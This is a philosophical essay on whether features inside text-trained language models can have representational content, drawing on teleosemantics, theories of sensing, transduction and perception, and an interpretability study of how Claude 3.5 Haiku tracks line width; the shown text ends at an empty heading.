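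Harnad proposes that symbols need a base of two kinds of nonsymbolic representation. Iconic representations are analog copies of the patterns that objects cast on the sense organs, such as the shape of a horse on the retina. They let a person tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are, but not identify something as a horse, because there are too many icons and they blend into one another. Identification requires categorical representations, which keep only the features that reliably distinguish horses from things one might confuse with them. The most elementary symbols name these categories, and other symbols get their meaning from combinations of these names. If all content needs such a base and text does not supply one, a text-trained model's features mean nothing in themselves.

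Coelho Mollo and Millière object that Harnad has only linked one kind of representation to another. His proposal connects the symbol "horse" to a sensory representation but does not explain how that representation connects to horses. If it does so by resembling them, then the symbol's grounding depends on that resemblance, which leaves open whether non-sensory states might also stand in a suitable relation to the world.

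This is a little unfair to Harnad. An iconic representation is a copy of a pattern on the retina, and that pattern is a physical effect of the horse, not another symbol, so his chain does end outside the system. But a defence that appeals to physical effects favours the senses less clearly, because the text people write about a bridge is also partly an effect of the bridge, though a much less direct one. Harnad would need to explain why a causal chain through the retina can supply meaning while one through other people's writing cannot. The objection shows only that the lack of sense organs does not settle the matter, not that text is enough.

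### Interpretability in the place of neuroscience

In her methodological argument, Neander supports her view by appealing to the functions that cognitive science posits. Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, might similarly support the view that features have content, but only if its explanations involve functions that a feature can fail to perform, and not just correlations and effects.

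Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, sort the evidence about the bridge feature into sensitivity to the bridge, specificity to it, and causal efficacy. The first two are correlations and the third is an effect. The feature's weak activity on other landmarks makes it less specific, but none of this evidence makes that activity a mistake.

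Beckmann and Queloz's explanation of why features arise comes closer. They argue that a model learns to distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge if this helps it predict the next token, and that it never learns a distinction that makes no difference to prediction. If training gives features functions, this is the right form of explanation, because it accounts for a feature by what the feature did. But the feature improved predictions, and that does not yet give it a function directed at a bridge.

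Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations in a language model represents a property of the input. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform a task, and it must be possible for an activation to misrepresent the property. In one of her examples, the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. Harding wants to make such suggestions testable.

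To test for information, a researcher trains a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict the property from the activations. The quantity of interest is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

where $Z$ is the property, $h$ is the activation, and $H$ measures uncertainty. The probe's expected error sets an upper limit on the last term. If the error is low enough, the activations must therefore reveal a good deal about the property. To test for use, the researcher removes the information about the property from an activation, leaves the rest as unchanged as possible, and checks whether the output gets worse.

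Neither test shows that an activation is incorrect. Harding judges that by the task, which she treats as a set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is. Roughly, an activation misrepresents if it leads later layers to process the input as though it had a property it lacks. But to avoid the grounding problem, she stipulates the task instead of deriving it from the model's history, so the standard of error comes from the researcher.

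Harding intends her criteria to be usable by defenders of different theories, including Neander's and Millikan's, who will sometimes disagree about what counts as an error. A model may go wrong because its earlier layers malfunction, or because its inputs differ from its earlier inputs. She notes that theorists who follow Neander's earlier work will usually deny that the second case is misrepresentation. On that view, some mistakes that a researcher would explain as a feature misrepresenting something would not be misrepresentations.

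Millière and Buckner, who build on Harding's work, write that tests of information and use cannot distinguish a representation from a mere causal intermediary, which cannot be wrong. They hold that only a theory of function can supply the standard of correctness, typically by appealing to a history of selection.

Once a theory has supplied the standard, they describe a further test. Suppose the model follows a singular subject with a plural verb. The researcher checks whether a probe reads the activation as "plural". If it does, the researcher shifts the activation towards "singular" and leaves the other information alone. If the model now produces a singular verb, there is some evidence that misrepresentation caused the mistake. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reasons similarly about a small network that compares faces. It calls it natural to say that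 part of the network misrepresents two inputs as the same, and suggests that this may help to explain the network's wrong answer.

Others do without the criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything on their own, so a test for whether something is a representation need not mention error. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls Harding's third criterion redundant for its purposes. Features may still misrepresent, but these positions make it harder to claim that the study of language models relies on functions that can fail, as Neander thinks physiology does.

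The contrast with neuroscience may be smaller than this suggests. *Use and usability* (2026) argues that information alone does not allow for misrepresentation in the brain either. Saying that a brain misrepresents a face-like object as a face requires a further assumption, such as that faces matter more to the animal. The assumption could instead be about format. If only information that a linear decoder can extract counts as usable, even the best linear decoder will make mistakes, and these may count as misrepresentations.

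Neander would appeal to physiology and evolution to justify the first kind of assumption for animals, and one could appeal to training to justify it for models. Harding observes that tasks are easier to specify for machine learning models than for organisms, because training optimises an explicit objective. But pre-training and later tuning have different objectives, and researchers often want to explain how a model performs tasks that nobody optimised it for.

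So the methodological argument does not carry over as it stands. It needs a science that already posits functions that can fail. In interpretability, at least as Millière and Buckner describe it, researchers need the theory to supply the functions before they can identify errors. Their findings may then show which states perform a function, but they are not independent evidence that content depends on functions. The claim that the bridge feature has content therefore lacks one possible source of support, but this is not evidence that the feature has no content.

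The test for misrepresentation would also leave it unclear whether the bridge feature represents a bridge or a piece of text. Whether a subject is singular is a fact about the sentence, and Harding says that all the properties she discusses can be understood in linguistic terms. A researcher who trained a probe for the bridge would presumably label passages by whether they mentioned it. An activation on a passage about the Brooklyn Bridge would then count as an error, whether the feature had misrepresented a bridge or the text.

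## Can token embeddings count as sensory input?

Neander's theory can give the bridge feature a content only if the feature belongs to a sensory or perceptual system, and in a text-trained model such a system could sense only text. Chalmers says that whether textual input to a language model counts as a sense depends on the definition. The ordinary notion of sensing, he says, has three elements: senses take in something from outside, they involve a rich kind of experience, and they represent things in an analog or picture-like way. Something can lack one of these and still count as sensing, as unconscious perception does. Chalmers counts any one of the three as enough, and on that definition a language model has a sense. But he chooses the definition to be fair to a view he is arguing against, that thinking requires sensing, and does not defend it as an account of what a sense is.

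Neander's theory covers unconscious states, so a lack of experience would not exclude a model's features. Whether they have the right format depends on the features themselves, not on what reaches the model. Receiving input seems too little to count as sensing. Pressing keys is the only ordinary way to affect a pocket calculator, but hardly anyone would say that the calculator senses numbers. Philosophers have proposed narrower tests, but applying them first requires distinguishing four things that "token input" can mean.

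### Four things called token input

What reaches the network is a series of token numbers, which a separate program, the tokeniser, has already produced from the text. These numbers are arbitrary, and a little algebra shows that their size makes no difference to the network. Let $E$ be the embedding table, with one row per token, and let $e_t$ be a column of zeros with a single 1 in place $t$. Looking up token $t$ gives the vector

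$$x_t = E^\top e_t$$

Suppose we renumber the whole vocabulary and use a permutation matrix $P$ to reorder the rows of the table to match. The lookup still gives the same result, since $(PE)^\top (Pe_t) = E^\top P^\top P e_t = x_t$. Any two of the columns $e_t$ are the same distance apart, so their numbering does not make tokens 5,001 and 5,002 any more alike for the network than tokens 5,001 and 90,000.

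The vector $x_t$ is the token embedding, which is the same wherever the token occurs. A token also cannot be faint or blurred. A light receptor in the eye, by contrast, responds differently to the same lamp depending on how bright the lamp is and how long the eye has been in the dark.

A receptor responds similarly to two nearby wavelengths because the wavelengths themselves are similar. The token IDs that a model receives are arbitrary, so their embeddings have no similarities to preserve from the input. Two tokens instead have nearby embeddings if people use them in similar contexts. So although the embedding comes first in processing, it holds the sort of information about a word that a human reader normally retrieves after recognising it.

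A model also needs to know the order of its tokens. GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, adds a learned vector for each position to the token embedding. Llama leaves the embedding alone and uses position inside the attention step, where it compares a vector $q$ from one position $m$ with a vector $k$ from another position $n$. It first rotates each by an angle that depends on its position. Writing $R_m$ for the rotation at position $m$,

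$$(R_m q)^\top (R_n k) = q^\top R_{n-m}\, k$$

so the comparison depends only on how far apart the tokens are. This signal comes from the program's count of tokens and not from any token. The nearest counterpart in vision is probably the place on the retina where the light falls, although in the eye that is a physical fact about the stimulus.

The fourth thing is the contextual activation, which is where the bridge feature and the Eiffel Tower feature are found. It depends on the preceding text as well as the token, so it is already the product of processing. If any of this counts as perception, the arrival of a token number at a position would be the stimulus, the embedding would be something like a receptor state, and the contextual activations would be later states, some of which might be perceptual. Calling embeddings "sensory input" therefore blurs the distinction between the input and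 what is at most the first response to it.

### The marks of a sense

Biologists have had to decide whether unfamiliar organs are sense organs. The star-nosed mole has a ring of fleshy tentacles around its nose. At different times, researchers took this organ to be electrical, chemical or tactile. Keeley (2013), in *Nonhuman Animal Senses*, uses the name "star-nosed mole problem" for the general question of which senses to attribute to an organism. According to Gray (2012), in *On the Nature of the Senses*, Keeley's 2002 answer was that a genuine sense requires a suitably wired organ that is "historically dedicated to facilitating behavior with respect to an identifiable physical class of energy". Physicists identify the classes of energy, neurobiologists find the organ, behavioural scientists check that the animal uses it, and evolutionary biologists confirm that it evolved to respond to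 that energy.

A language model meets some of these conditions. If "organ" can mean any part that does the right job, the embedding table qualifies, since it responds to differences outside the network and passes them to the later layers. The model's behaviour depends on the table, and if training gives functions, the table also has a history of dedication. In a model such as Llama 3.1 8B, which has separate input and output tables, the training text shapes a row of the input table only through passages that contain that row's token.

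Some rows lack this history. In 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins described tokens that made some of OpenAI's models behave erratically. One was "SolidGoldMagikarp", a username that was in the vocabulary but probably appeared very rarely in the training text. Such a row resembles a receptor that was never connected to anything the animal did, and it presumably would not qualify under Keeley's marks.

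Tokens are hard to tie to one kind of energy. The same token can travel as light in a cable, as magnetism on a disk and as charge in a memory chip, and the model responds the same way each time. The model does not sense the charge, even though charge is what physically affects the hardware. Keeley's article on electroreception gives a comparable case. People can detect a 9-volt battery by touching it to the tongue, but Keeley denies that they have an electric sense, because they have no organ dedicated to electricity. Similarly, a stray charge in a chip might change what a model writes, but training did not select the model for responding to charge.

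Biologists were careful about this distinction even for fish. Early in the twentieth century, George Parker and Anne van Heusen found that blindfolded catfish reacted to metal rods at a distance but to glass and wooden rods only on contact. They did not claim to have found a new sense, because the electric current from the metal might have been overstimulating the taste buds. The persuasive evidence came in the 1960s, when Theodore Bullock and colleagues recorded from the nerves of weakly electric fish. The nerves responded when a conducting or insulating object passed nearby but showed no significant response to a brush on the skin or a weak water current. By that standard, a model's ability to answer questions about a text shows that the text affects the model, but is little evidence that the model has a sense.

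Gray argues that Keeley relies too much on classes of energy to separate one sense from another. A pit viper's eyes and heat-sensitive pits both respond to electromagnetic radiation, yet biologists count them as two senses. Vampire bats may have an organ that responds to both radiant heat and kinetic energy, which biologists count as one sense. But this argument does little to support counting token embeddings as sensory input, because Gray still allows that a sense must be sensitive to some physical stimulus.

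A better defence would be that Keeley based his criteria for a sense on animals. He sees reason to treat human and animal senses together because the same processes of evolution and development formed both. Language models have no comparable connection to animals, so one could say that their failure to meet the energy condition shows only that the condition is too biological. This defence would be reasonable if the question were about senses in general, but the question here is whether Neander's theory applies, and she defends that theory by appealing to what the sciences of mind and brain posit. The relevant notion of a sense therefore seems to be the one those sciences use, and tokens do not satisfy it as Keeley describes it.

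Gray also discusses Matthew Nudds, who doubts that any set of criteria can distinguish the senses. Nudds thinks people distinguish them largely by convention, because it is useful to know how someone perceived a thing as well as that they perceived it. If you know a witness saw a crash rather than just heard it, you know more about what else they can tell you. On this view, there may be no deep fact about whether text is a sense, but calling it one would be of little use, because a text-trained model could perceive things only through text.

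### Transduction

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1981), in *How direct is visual perception?*, offer a test that does not mention energy. They were arguing against the psychologist James Gibson, who held that people perceive their surroundings directly, without inference. Fodor and Pylyshyn think that perception usually does involve inference, but they accept that inferences need premises and that some premises must come from elsewhere. Transducers supply them. The usual technical definition, a mechanism that converts information from one physical form to another, is too generous, because a whole person would then be a transducer for shoes, or for genuine paintings by Leonardo da Vinci. They propose instead that a system detects a property only if

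1. the system goes into a certain state whenever the property occurs, and
2. this would still be true if one broke the property's correlations with other properties.

The second condition explains why eyes detect light and not the arrangement of objects in a room. The two usually occur together, but what people see depends on the light. They see objects when a hologram produces the same light without the objects, and they see nothing when the lamp is off, even though the objects haven't moved.

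Suppose that a guidebook and a program that strings words together at random happen to produce the same sentence containing the words "Golden Gate Bridge". The embeddings are identical, even though only the guidebook's sentence has anything to do with the bridge. Now suppose that a writer replaces the bridge's name with a nickname throughout the guidebook. The embeddings change even though the subject stays the same. So the embedding table detects which token it receives, not the bridge, the writer's intention or the truth of the sentence. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that a system is in a sense free of illusions about whatever it detects. This is true of the table, which never gives a token the wrong embedding as long as the hardware works.

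Fodor and Pylyshyn hold that a generalisation survives this kind of test only if it is a law. There are laws about gold but none about "my grandmother's favorite metal", even if her favourite is gold, because the laws about gold would still hold if her taste changed. The link between the word "bridge" and its embedding doesn't seem to be a law either, since it would fail if a different tokeniser gave the word a different number or split it in two. The link between the number and the embedding is safer, but it holds because engineers built the lookup that way, and someone who thinks that all laws belong to physics would not accept it as a law. On that view, detectors can respond to wavelength or pressure but not to something's being a sentence of English, and presumably not to its being token 5,001 either.

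The argument with Gibson depended on the same issue. Turvey, Shaw and colleagues, replying on Gibson's side, observe that Fodor and Pylyshyn agree with him that if there were a law by which light specified what an object allows an animal to do with it, people could perceive this directly. What a system can detect therefore depends on what regularities its environment contains. A computer is an environment in which token numbers have extremely reliable effects. I would not put much weight on whether these regularities count as laws, and Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves prefer to identify perceptual mechanisms by what they do. By that standard, the embedding table resembles a transducer, because it gives the later layers their starting point without any inference about the current text.

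It is odd, though, to describe this as conversion from one physical form to another. When someone types a question, the keyboard has already converted finger pressure into character codes. The keyboard might count as the model's sense organ on Keeley's account, because it responds to a definite kind of physical event. But the network learned from stored files, and no keyboard took part in its training. If functions come from a history of selection, the network cannot have acquired the function of responding to key presses through a keyboard.

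### Stimulus-dependence and the model's own words

Keeley's marks and the transduction test concern the edge of a system, whereas Jacob Beck's 2018 criterion concerns the border between perception and cognition. Beck restates the criterion in *Between Perception and Thought*, where he says that perception needs ongoing stimulation of the senses and cognition can continue without it. You can remember and imagine in the dark, for example, but you cannot see. Ned Block objected that some simple judgements depend on a stimulus as much as seeing does. Beck answers that the stimulus only starts such judgements. If you look at Times Square and then close your eyes, you can continue to judge that it was crowded, but you no longer see it.

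A language model computes nothing until a token arrives, but it may be less stimulus-dependent than this suggests, because it can produce the tokens itself. When the model produces a token, the program adds it to the text, and the network looks up its embedding in the same table it uses for a user's words, so the vector is the same whoever wrote the word. A model can continue like this for thousands of tokens with no further outside input, and the bridge feature may be active throughout a story that the model is making up.

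If every token on this channel is a stimulus, then all of a language model's processing is stimulus-dependent. That includes working through a proof step by step, which is about as clear a case of cognition as there could be, if models have cognition at all. The criterion would then fail to separate perception from cognition. If only tokens from outside the model are stimuli, the criterion does separate them, but it doesn't sort the features into perceptual and cognitive ones. The same feature, responding to the same token, would be used perceptually when a user wrote the token and cognitively when the model did.

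A stimulus you produce yourself is still a stimulus. People hear their own voices and read their own notes, and both are perception. But people can also think without speaking or writing, which gives Beck something to contrast with perception. A text-trained model has much less that could serve as that contrast. It does compute a good deal between one token and the next, and researchers can keep a feature active artificially, as they did with the bridge feature in Claude, but it cannot compute for long without feeding an output token back in as input.

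Beck's distinction between starting a state and maintaining it is also hard to apply. Most programs that run language models store some results from earlier tokens so that they don't have to process the whole text again for each new one. Suppose a passage names the bridge once and the feature is still active 200 tokens later. If the program stores results, it processed the token that names the bridge only once, and that input is now gone, much like the view of Times Square. If the program recomputes everything, it processes that token again at every step. The activations are the same in both cases, apart from rounding, so it would be strange if turning off the storage made the feature perceptual.

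*On the Boundary Between Perception and Cognition*, a discussion of Beck's criterion, asks what counts as a stimulus, and whether signals sent straight to the visual cortex would. Tokens raise a similar problem, because they reach the network without passing through anything like a sense organ. Beck's formulation assumes that there are senses. He says perception is tied to stimulation because the senses function to extract information from it. So even if some of a model's states were stimulus-dependent, this would show they were perceptual only if tokens already counted as stimulation of a sense.

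Beck has since changed the account, and O'Callaghan summarises the new version in *An adverbialist approach to the perception-cognition distinction*. A capacity is now perceptual if one can exercise it in a stimulus-dependent way and cognitive if one can exercise it in a stimulus-independent way. Some capacities are both, and Beck and O'Callaghan count those associated with language among them. This version fits language models better, since it allows a single feature to work in both ways. However, Beck notes that seeing the numeral "1" activates people's sense of number, but he denies that they thereby see the number one, just as seeing the word "red" is not seeing red. Likewise, if a model perceived anything through the words "Golden Gate Bridge", it would perceive the words rather than the bridge.

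*Perception needs modular stimulus-control* (2023) adds a second condition. It agrees with Beck that perceptual processes have the function of being controlled by stimuli, but it also requires them to be modular, meaning roughly that they cannot draw on everything the system knows. It objects to a rival account for classifying processes that use knowledge of grammar as perceptual. By this standard, very little in a language model could be perception. The embedding lookup draws only on its own table, but the layers above it use grammar and general knowledge from early on. *Border Disputes* (Clarke and Beck, 2023) surveys several more permissive modular views, including one on which perception is a whole hierarchy of modules, each with its own store of information. Nobody has shown that a language model's layers divide this way.

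### The case for each answer

The best argument for counting tokens as sensory input is that there is no other candidate. While a model is in use, the world can affect its processing only by changing its tokens, and everything it computes starts from them. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) describes tokens as the bridge from the shared world to the model's private one. Tokens are discrete and uniform, but so are the nerve impulses that reach the brain from the eye, and no one thinks this prevents people from seeing. Someone who finds the energy condition too narrow, and who accepts the regularities inside a computer as lawlike, could reasonably conclude that the embedding table is a transducer with tokens as its input.

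Several papers on language models emphasise how token input differs from human perception. *A blind spot for large language models* (2023) points out that when someone types "cat", ChatGPT has no access to the shapes of the letters on the screen, because the word is converted into numbers before the model begins to respond. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts people, who read for meaning, with models, which operate only on token numbers. According to *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), human perception organises what it receives into objects, agents and opportunities for action, while a model at the equivalent stage has "only a formal partitioning of text".

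These comparisons are not quite fair, because they match the end of human perception with the beginning of a model's processing. The retina does not detect agents or intentions either. It divides up an image in a fairly mechanical way, and later stages organise the result. A model might also organise its input later, in the layers above the embeddings.

The remark about partitioning contains a stronger point, however. Developers fix the tokeniser before they train the network, and training does not change it. Much of hearing speech consists in finding where one unit stops and the next begins, but the tokeniser does this for the network in advance. So training never selected the network for finding tokens in anything. It matters less by itself that tokens are conventional, since spoken words are conventional too and people perceive them. But people perceive a spoken word by perceiving a sound,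 whereas the network has nothing to respond to except an arbitrary number that picks out a row of the embedding table. This makes tokens seem more like the calculator's keys than like light.

I think the case against counting token embeddings as sensory input is somewhat stronger, but it depends on how text reaches most current models, and some models receive text differently.

### Bytes and pixels

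A byte-level model has no learned tokeniser. Google's ByT5 (2021) takes text as bytes, the units in which computers store it. There are only 256 possible bytes, and each English letter is one byte, so the network has to learn to group them into words. This answers the objection about segmentation, but the other objections still apply. The number assigned to each character is still a convention (a lower-case "a" is 97), the network still looks up one fixed vector for each byte, and byte 97 is no more like byte 98 than like any other. Bytes are therefore smaller units than tokens, but they are no more like a physical stimulus.

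Models that read text as images are a better test. PIXEL, which Phillip Rust and colleagues introduced in 2022, has no vocabulary at all. A program draws the text as a picture and cuts the picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. The model learned by filling in squares that the researchers had hidden. Where a token-based model looks up a row in a table, PIXEL calculates a vector from the pixel values $p$ of each square, so that for two squares

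$$x - x' = W(p - p')$$

where $W$ is a learned matrix. A small change in how a letter looks therefore makes only a small change in the vector. The Latin letter "A" and the Cyrillic letter "А" show the difference. They have different bytes and normally different tokens, but in many fonts they look the same, and then PIXEL cannot tell them apart, as a human reader could not. Rust and colleagues found that PIXEL handled scripts absent from its training text much better than BERT, a comparable token-based model, and coped better with misspellings and lookalike characters. It did slightly worse on text in the Latin alphabet.

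By the transduction test, PIXEL detects patterns of pixels. Changing the font changes the vectors but not the words, so the network has to work out the words from the pixels. Its early layers can have functions that resemble those of early vision, such as responding to strokes or letter shapes. Keeley's energy condition remains a problem, because a program supplied the pixel values and no light was involved. Chalmers similarly notes that image files are digital in their standard form, and he doubts that adding them changes much with respect to input, since language models already have inputs.

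DeepSeek-OCR, released in 2025, comes closer still. An image encoder compresses a picture of a page into a small number of vectors, and a language model writes out the text from them. DeepSeek reported about 97 per cent accuracy when a page had fewer than ten times as many text tokens as vectors, and about 60 per cent at twenty times. The training data included photographs of text in natural scenes, so some of the model's inputs originated in light. The model also separates two channels that a text-trained model combines, since the page comes in through the image encoder while the model's own words come back as ordinary tokens. We can therefore apply Beck's criterion by asking whether a state depends on the page or continues without it.

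If the same text arrives as pixels, the verdict should change for some features. A state that responds to a curved stroke in a pixel-reading model is a plausible candidate for a sensory-perceptual representation, and token-based models have nothing like it. But the verdict should not change for the bridge feature. Suppose a pixel-reading model had a feature, well above the early layers, that was active on the same passages as the one in Claude. The printed name is no more like the bridge than a token number is, and people wrote it for the same reasons. Similarly, a person who reads about a bridge takes in the words through their eyes, but the thoughts that result are not perceptions of the bridge.

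If someone pointed a camera at a newspaper, used ordinary software to convert the picture into text, and fed the text to Llama, the whole system would begin with a device that responds to light. Nothing inside Llama would be different, and its features would have the same training history, so on a theory that takes functions from history, their contents could not change. Adding a sense organ at the front therefore does not make the later states sensory. By the same reasoning, the lack of a sense organ is not a conclusive reason to exclude those states if training had selected them for doing what perceptual states do.

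| Criterion | Tokens | Bytes | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suitably connected organ | Met, if a part that does the job counts as an organ | As for tokens | Met in the same sense |
| A class of physical energy | Not met | Not met | Not met for text drawn by a program; arguably met for photographs |
| Use in behaviour | Met | Met | Met |
| A history of dedication | Met for tokens, though not for an energy, if training gives functions | Met for bytes, on the same assumption | Met for patterns of pixels, on the same assumption |
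| Transduction | Met for which token arrives, if the regularity counts as a law; not met for what the text is about | Met for which byte arrives, with the same proviso | Met for pixel values, with the same proviso; not met for words |
| Stimulus-dependence | No clear verdict, because the model's own words return as input | No clear verdict, for the same reason | Easier to apply where the page and the model's own words use different channels |
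| The network finds the units itself | No | Yes, for words | Yes, for letters and words |
| Similar stimuli produce similar first states | No | No | Yes |

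## Are any text-trained features nonconceptual and perceptual in kind?

Even if tokens can serve as a stimulus, we still need to ask which of the states a model computes from them are nonconceptual and perceptual. The best candidate so far is a group of states in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, rather than the bridge feature. The model uses these states to work out how much room is left on a line of text.

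### Two readings of "nonconceptual"

The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck pointed out in 2000 that "nonconceptual" can describe either a state or a content. The discussion so far has used the state reading, on which a state is nonconceptual if its bearer can be in it without having the relevant concepts. On the content reading, a belief's content is made of concepts, while a perception's content is made of something else, such as properties and locations. Perception and belief can differ on the state reading without differing on the content reading. If the contents of beliefs are also made of properties and locations, then seeing that a line is long and believing it could have exactly the same content, though only the belief would require the concept of a line.

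The state reading suits Neander's theory better. On many theories, a belief could have the same content that CT gives to the firing of the toad's T5-2 cells, but the toad needs no concept of a worm for those cells to fire.

To apply this reading, we need some idea of what having a concept involves, and the usual starting point is the generality constraint, which Gareth Evans proposed in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Under this constraint, anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. For example, someone who can think that the soup is hot and that the street is noisy must also be able to think that the street is hot. The toad's T5-2 cells do not seem to allow this kind of recombination. Their firing helps the toad catch what is in front of it, but the toad presumably cannot use the same state to wonder whether there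 was a worm there yesterday.

On the state reading, if a language model has no concepts, all its features are nonconceptual, including the bridge feature, because none of them can require concepts the model lacks. The condition would then exclude nothing, and the answer would depend entirely on whether the features were perceptual. If a model does have concepts, the bridge feature is one of the features most likely to be a concept, so it would probably fail the condition. A useful test therefore has to examine what a feature does in the model, not just whether we are willing to say that models have concepts.

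### Two marks of perception

Ned Block, in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023), argues that perception is by nature iconic, nonpropositional and nonconceptual. Roughly, representations are iconic if differences among them track and mirror differences among the things they represent. The height of the mercury in a thermometer is iconic in this sense, while the numeral "31" is not. A nonpropositional representation lacks the structure of a sentence, in which one part picks something out and another part describes it. Block allows that some thinking is iconic too, as when people use mental images, so an iconic format does not prove that a state is perceptual. His requirement is stricter than Neander's, because a state that gets its content from CT need not be an analog of anything.

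Tyler Burge is more concerned with the border between perception and mere sensitivity. A plant that grows towards a window is sensitive to light but does not see it. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Burge argues that perception requires constancies, capacities to represent a property as the same while the stimulation it causes varies. A door looks rectangular as it swings open, even though its image on the retina changes shape. In *Perceiving the World Outside* (2018), Peter Schulte uses constancy in a theory close to Neander's to explain why a perceptual state represents the door and not the light from it.

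### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines

Old emails, source code and court rulings often have lines with a fixed maximum width. To predict the next token in such text, a model has to determine whether the next word will fit on the line. People can usually see this at a glance. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues 2026, first published online in October 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku does it from tokens, which come without character counts or a mark at the right-hand edge.

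One of their prompts stops at "also called", 42 characters into a line, in a passage whose lines hold at most 50. If the passage is about element 13, the next word should be "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model starts a new line. If the passage is about element 50, the next word should be "tin", which fits, so the model writes it on the same line. The researchers also removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

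Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that respond to position in the line, counted in characters. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and the ranges overlap, so two features are usually active at once. The ranges get wider as the counts get higher, as they do in animals' neural responses to number. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place. Averaging the activations at each count from 1 to 150 gives 150 points along a twisted curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variance among them. If the points lay along a straight line instead, the model would need some very large activations to keep all 150 positions distinguishable.

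Claude 3.5 Haiku can take images as well as text, but line-breaking does not depend on this. Even the smallest Pythia model, which is text-only and has 70 million parameters, can do it. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on open models, also reports features that peak at particular positions in the line, and finds that automatic labels often miss their role in counting.

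The computation in Haiku has four main steps:

1. **Token lengths.** A token's embedding already reflects how many characters the token has. Nothing in the token's number reveals this, so the model must have learned it during training.
2. **The count.** Attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier positions, attend to the last line break and the tokens after it. Each head contributes a rough estimate, based on the number of tokens since the break and an average of about four characters per token, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. Five heads in the first layer together predict the count quite well ($R^2 = 0.93$), and adding heads from the second layer raises this to 0.97.
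3. **Distance from the edge.** At each line break, a similar process gives the width of the line that has just ended. Later heads compare the two quantities. If $u_i$ is the vector for a count of $i$ and $v_k$ the vector for a width of $k$, a head's matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ make $(W_Q u_i)^\top (W_K v_k)$ largest when $k$ is slightly more than $i$, so the head responds most as the line is about to run out. One such head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but several heads with different offsets can tell them apart.
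4. **The decision.** Near the end of the network, the number of characters left and the length of the likely next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can then separate the cases in which the word fits from those in which it does not.

To check that the model uses the curve, the researchers removed the dimensions containing it from an early layer. This had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. They also altered the count at the end of the aluminum prompt by subtracting the average activation $\mu_{42}$ for the true count and adding the average for some other count $c$:

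$$a' = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

Making this change within the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.

Some of the heads that attend to line breaks also attend to the string "@@", which in a common format for recording code changes marks a place where it can make sense to start counting. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length, the heads attended to both the string and the line break, and the model no longer predicted the break properly. They then tried 180 two-character strings. Most had a moderate effect and usually left the line break as the most likely next token, but a few, mostly from code, disrupted the prediction badly. They call these inputs visual illusions, comparing them to the arrowheads that make one of two equal lines look longer, but say they are not claiming a direct analogy with human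 vision.

### Is the count a percept?

The count states seem to have the right format. Nearby counts have nearby vectors, and a change in the count moves the state along the curve. But if we measure similarity by the angle between vectors, it falls below zero and then rises again as two counts move apart, so two distant counts can have more similar vectors than two closer ones. Distance along the curve does preserve the order of the counts, and it seems the natural measure for a theory like CDAT, which needs a definite relation among the states to match with a relation among the counts.

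However, other researchers have found similar rippled curves for the years of the twentieth century and the dates in a year. A representation of the year 1969 is unlikely to be a percept, even if it lies on such a curve. An analog format may just be an efficient way for a network to store any ordered quantity, so finding one does not show that the network perceives the quantity.

The evidence for perceptual constancy is weaker. Many different strings of tokens produce the same character count, so the states do track one property through changing input. But a light meter also gives the same reading for many patterns of light, and it does not perceive anything. In vision, a door's image on the retina is compatible with many shapes of door, and the visual system has to go beyond the image to settle on one. The tokens in a line, by contrast, determine its number of characters exactly, by addition.

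The width limit is a better case, because the text does not settle it. Suppose line $j$ has $L_j$ characters and the next line begins with a word of $w_j$ characters that would not fit. Then the limit $k$ must satisfy

$$\max_j L_j \le k < \min_j\,(L_j + 1 + w_j)$$

Gurnee and colleagues give the example of the opening of the Gettysburg Address, wrapped at 40 characters. Its first line has 34 characters and the next word is "fathers", so the limit could be anything from 34 to 41. The second line has exactly 40 and the next word is "a", which leaves 40 or 41. A model that computed a single limit from lines of varying length would be doing something like what the eye does with the door. But the researchers do not address how the model combines the widths of earlier lines. It might take the longest or a weighted average of recent ones. The line-break features they describe respond to the width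 of the line that just ended, so it is still open whether the model shows constancy for the limit.

One might also object that counting characters is more like measuring a walk by counting steps than like seeing how long a line is. In 2006, Matthias Wittlinger and colleagues put stilts on desert ants that had walked from their nest to some food. The ants walked too far on the way home, apparently because they were relying on the number of steps they had taken on the way out. Such a tally draws on the senses but is not obviously a perception of distance. Haiku's count is a little more like judging a line by eye, because at each token the attention heads draw directly on the earlier tokens of the line and don't have to keep a running total.

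The count can be inaccurate. A probe that reads it from early activations is typically off by about five characters, which Gurnee and colleagues take to indicate some noise in the representation itself. It is less clear whether "@@" makes the count states misrepresent anything. Restarting the count at "@@" in ordinary prose is an error if the states' function is to track characters since the line began, but not if it is to track characters since the last thing that usually starts a count. The illusion experiments measured attention and the model's predictions, so they do not show which function the states have. A theory that bases functions on history would need evidence from training.

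### What CDAT would say

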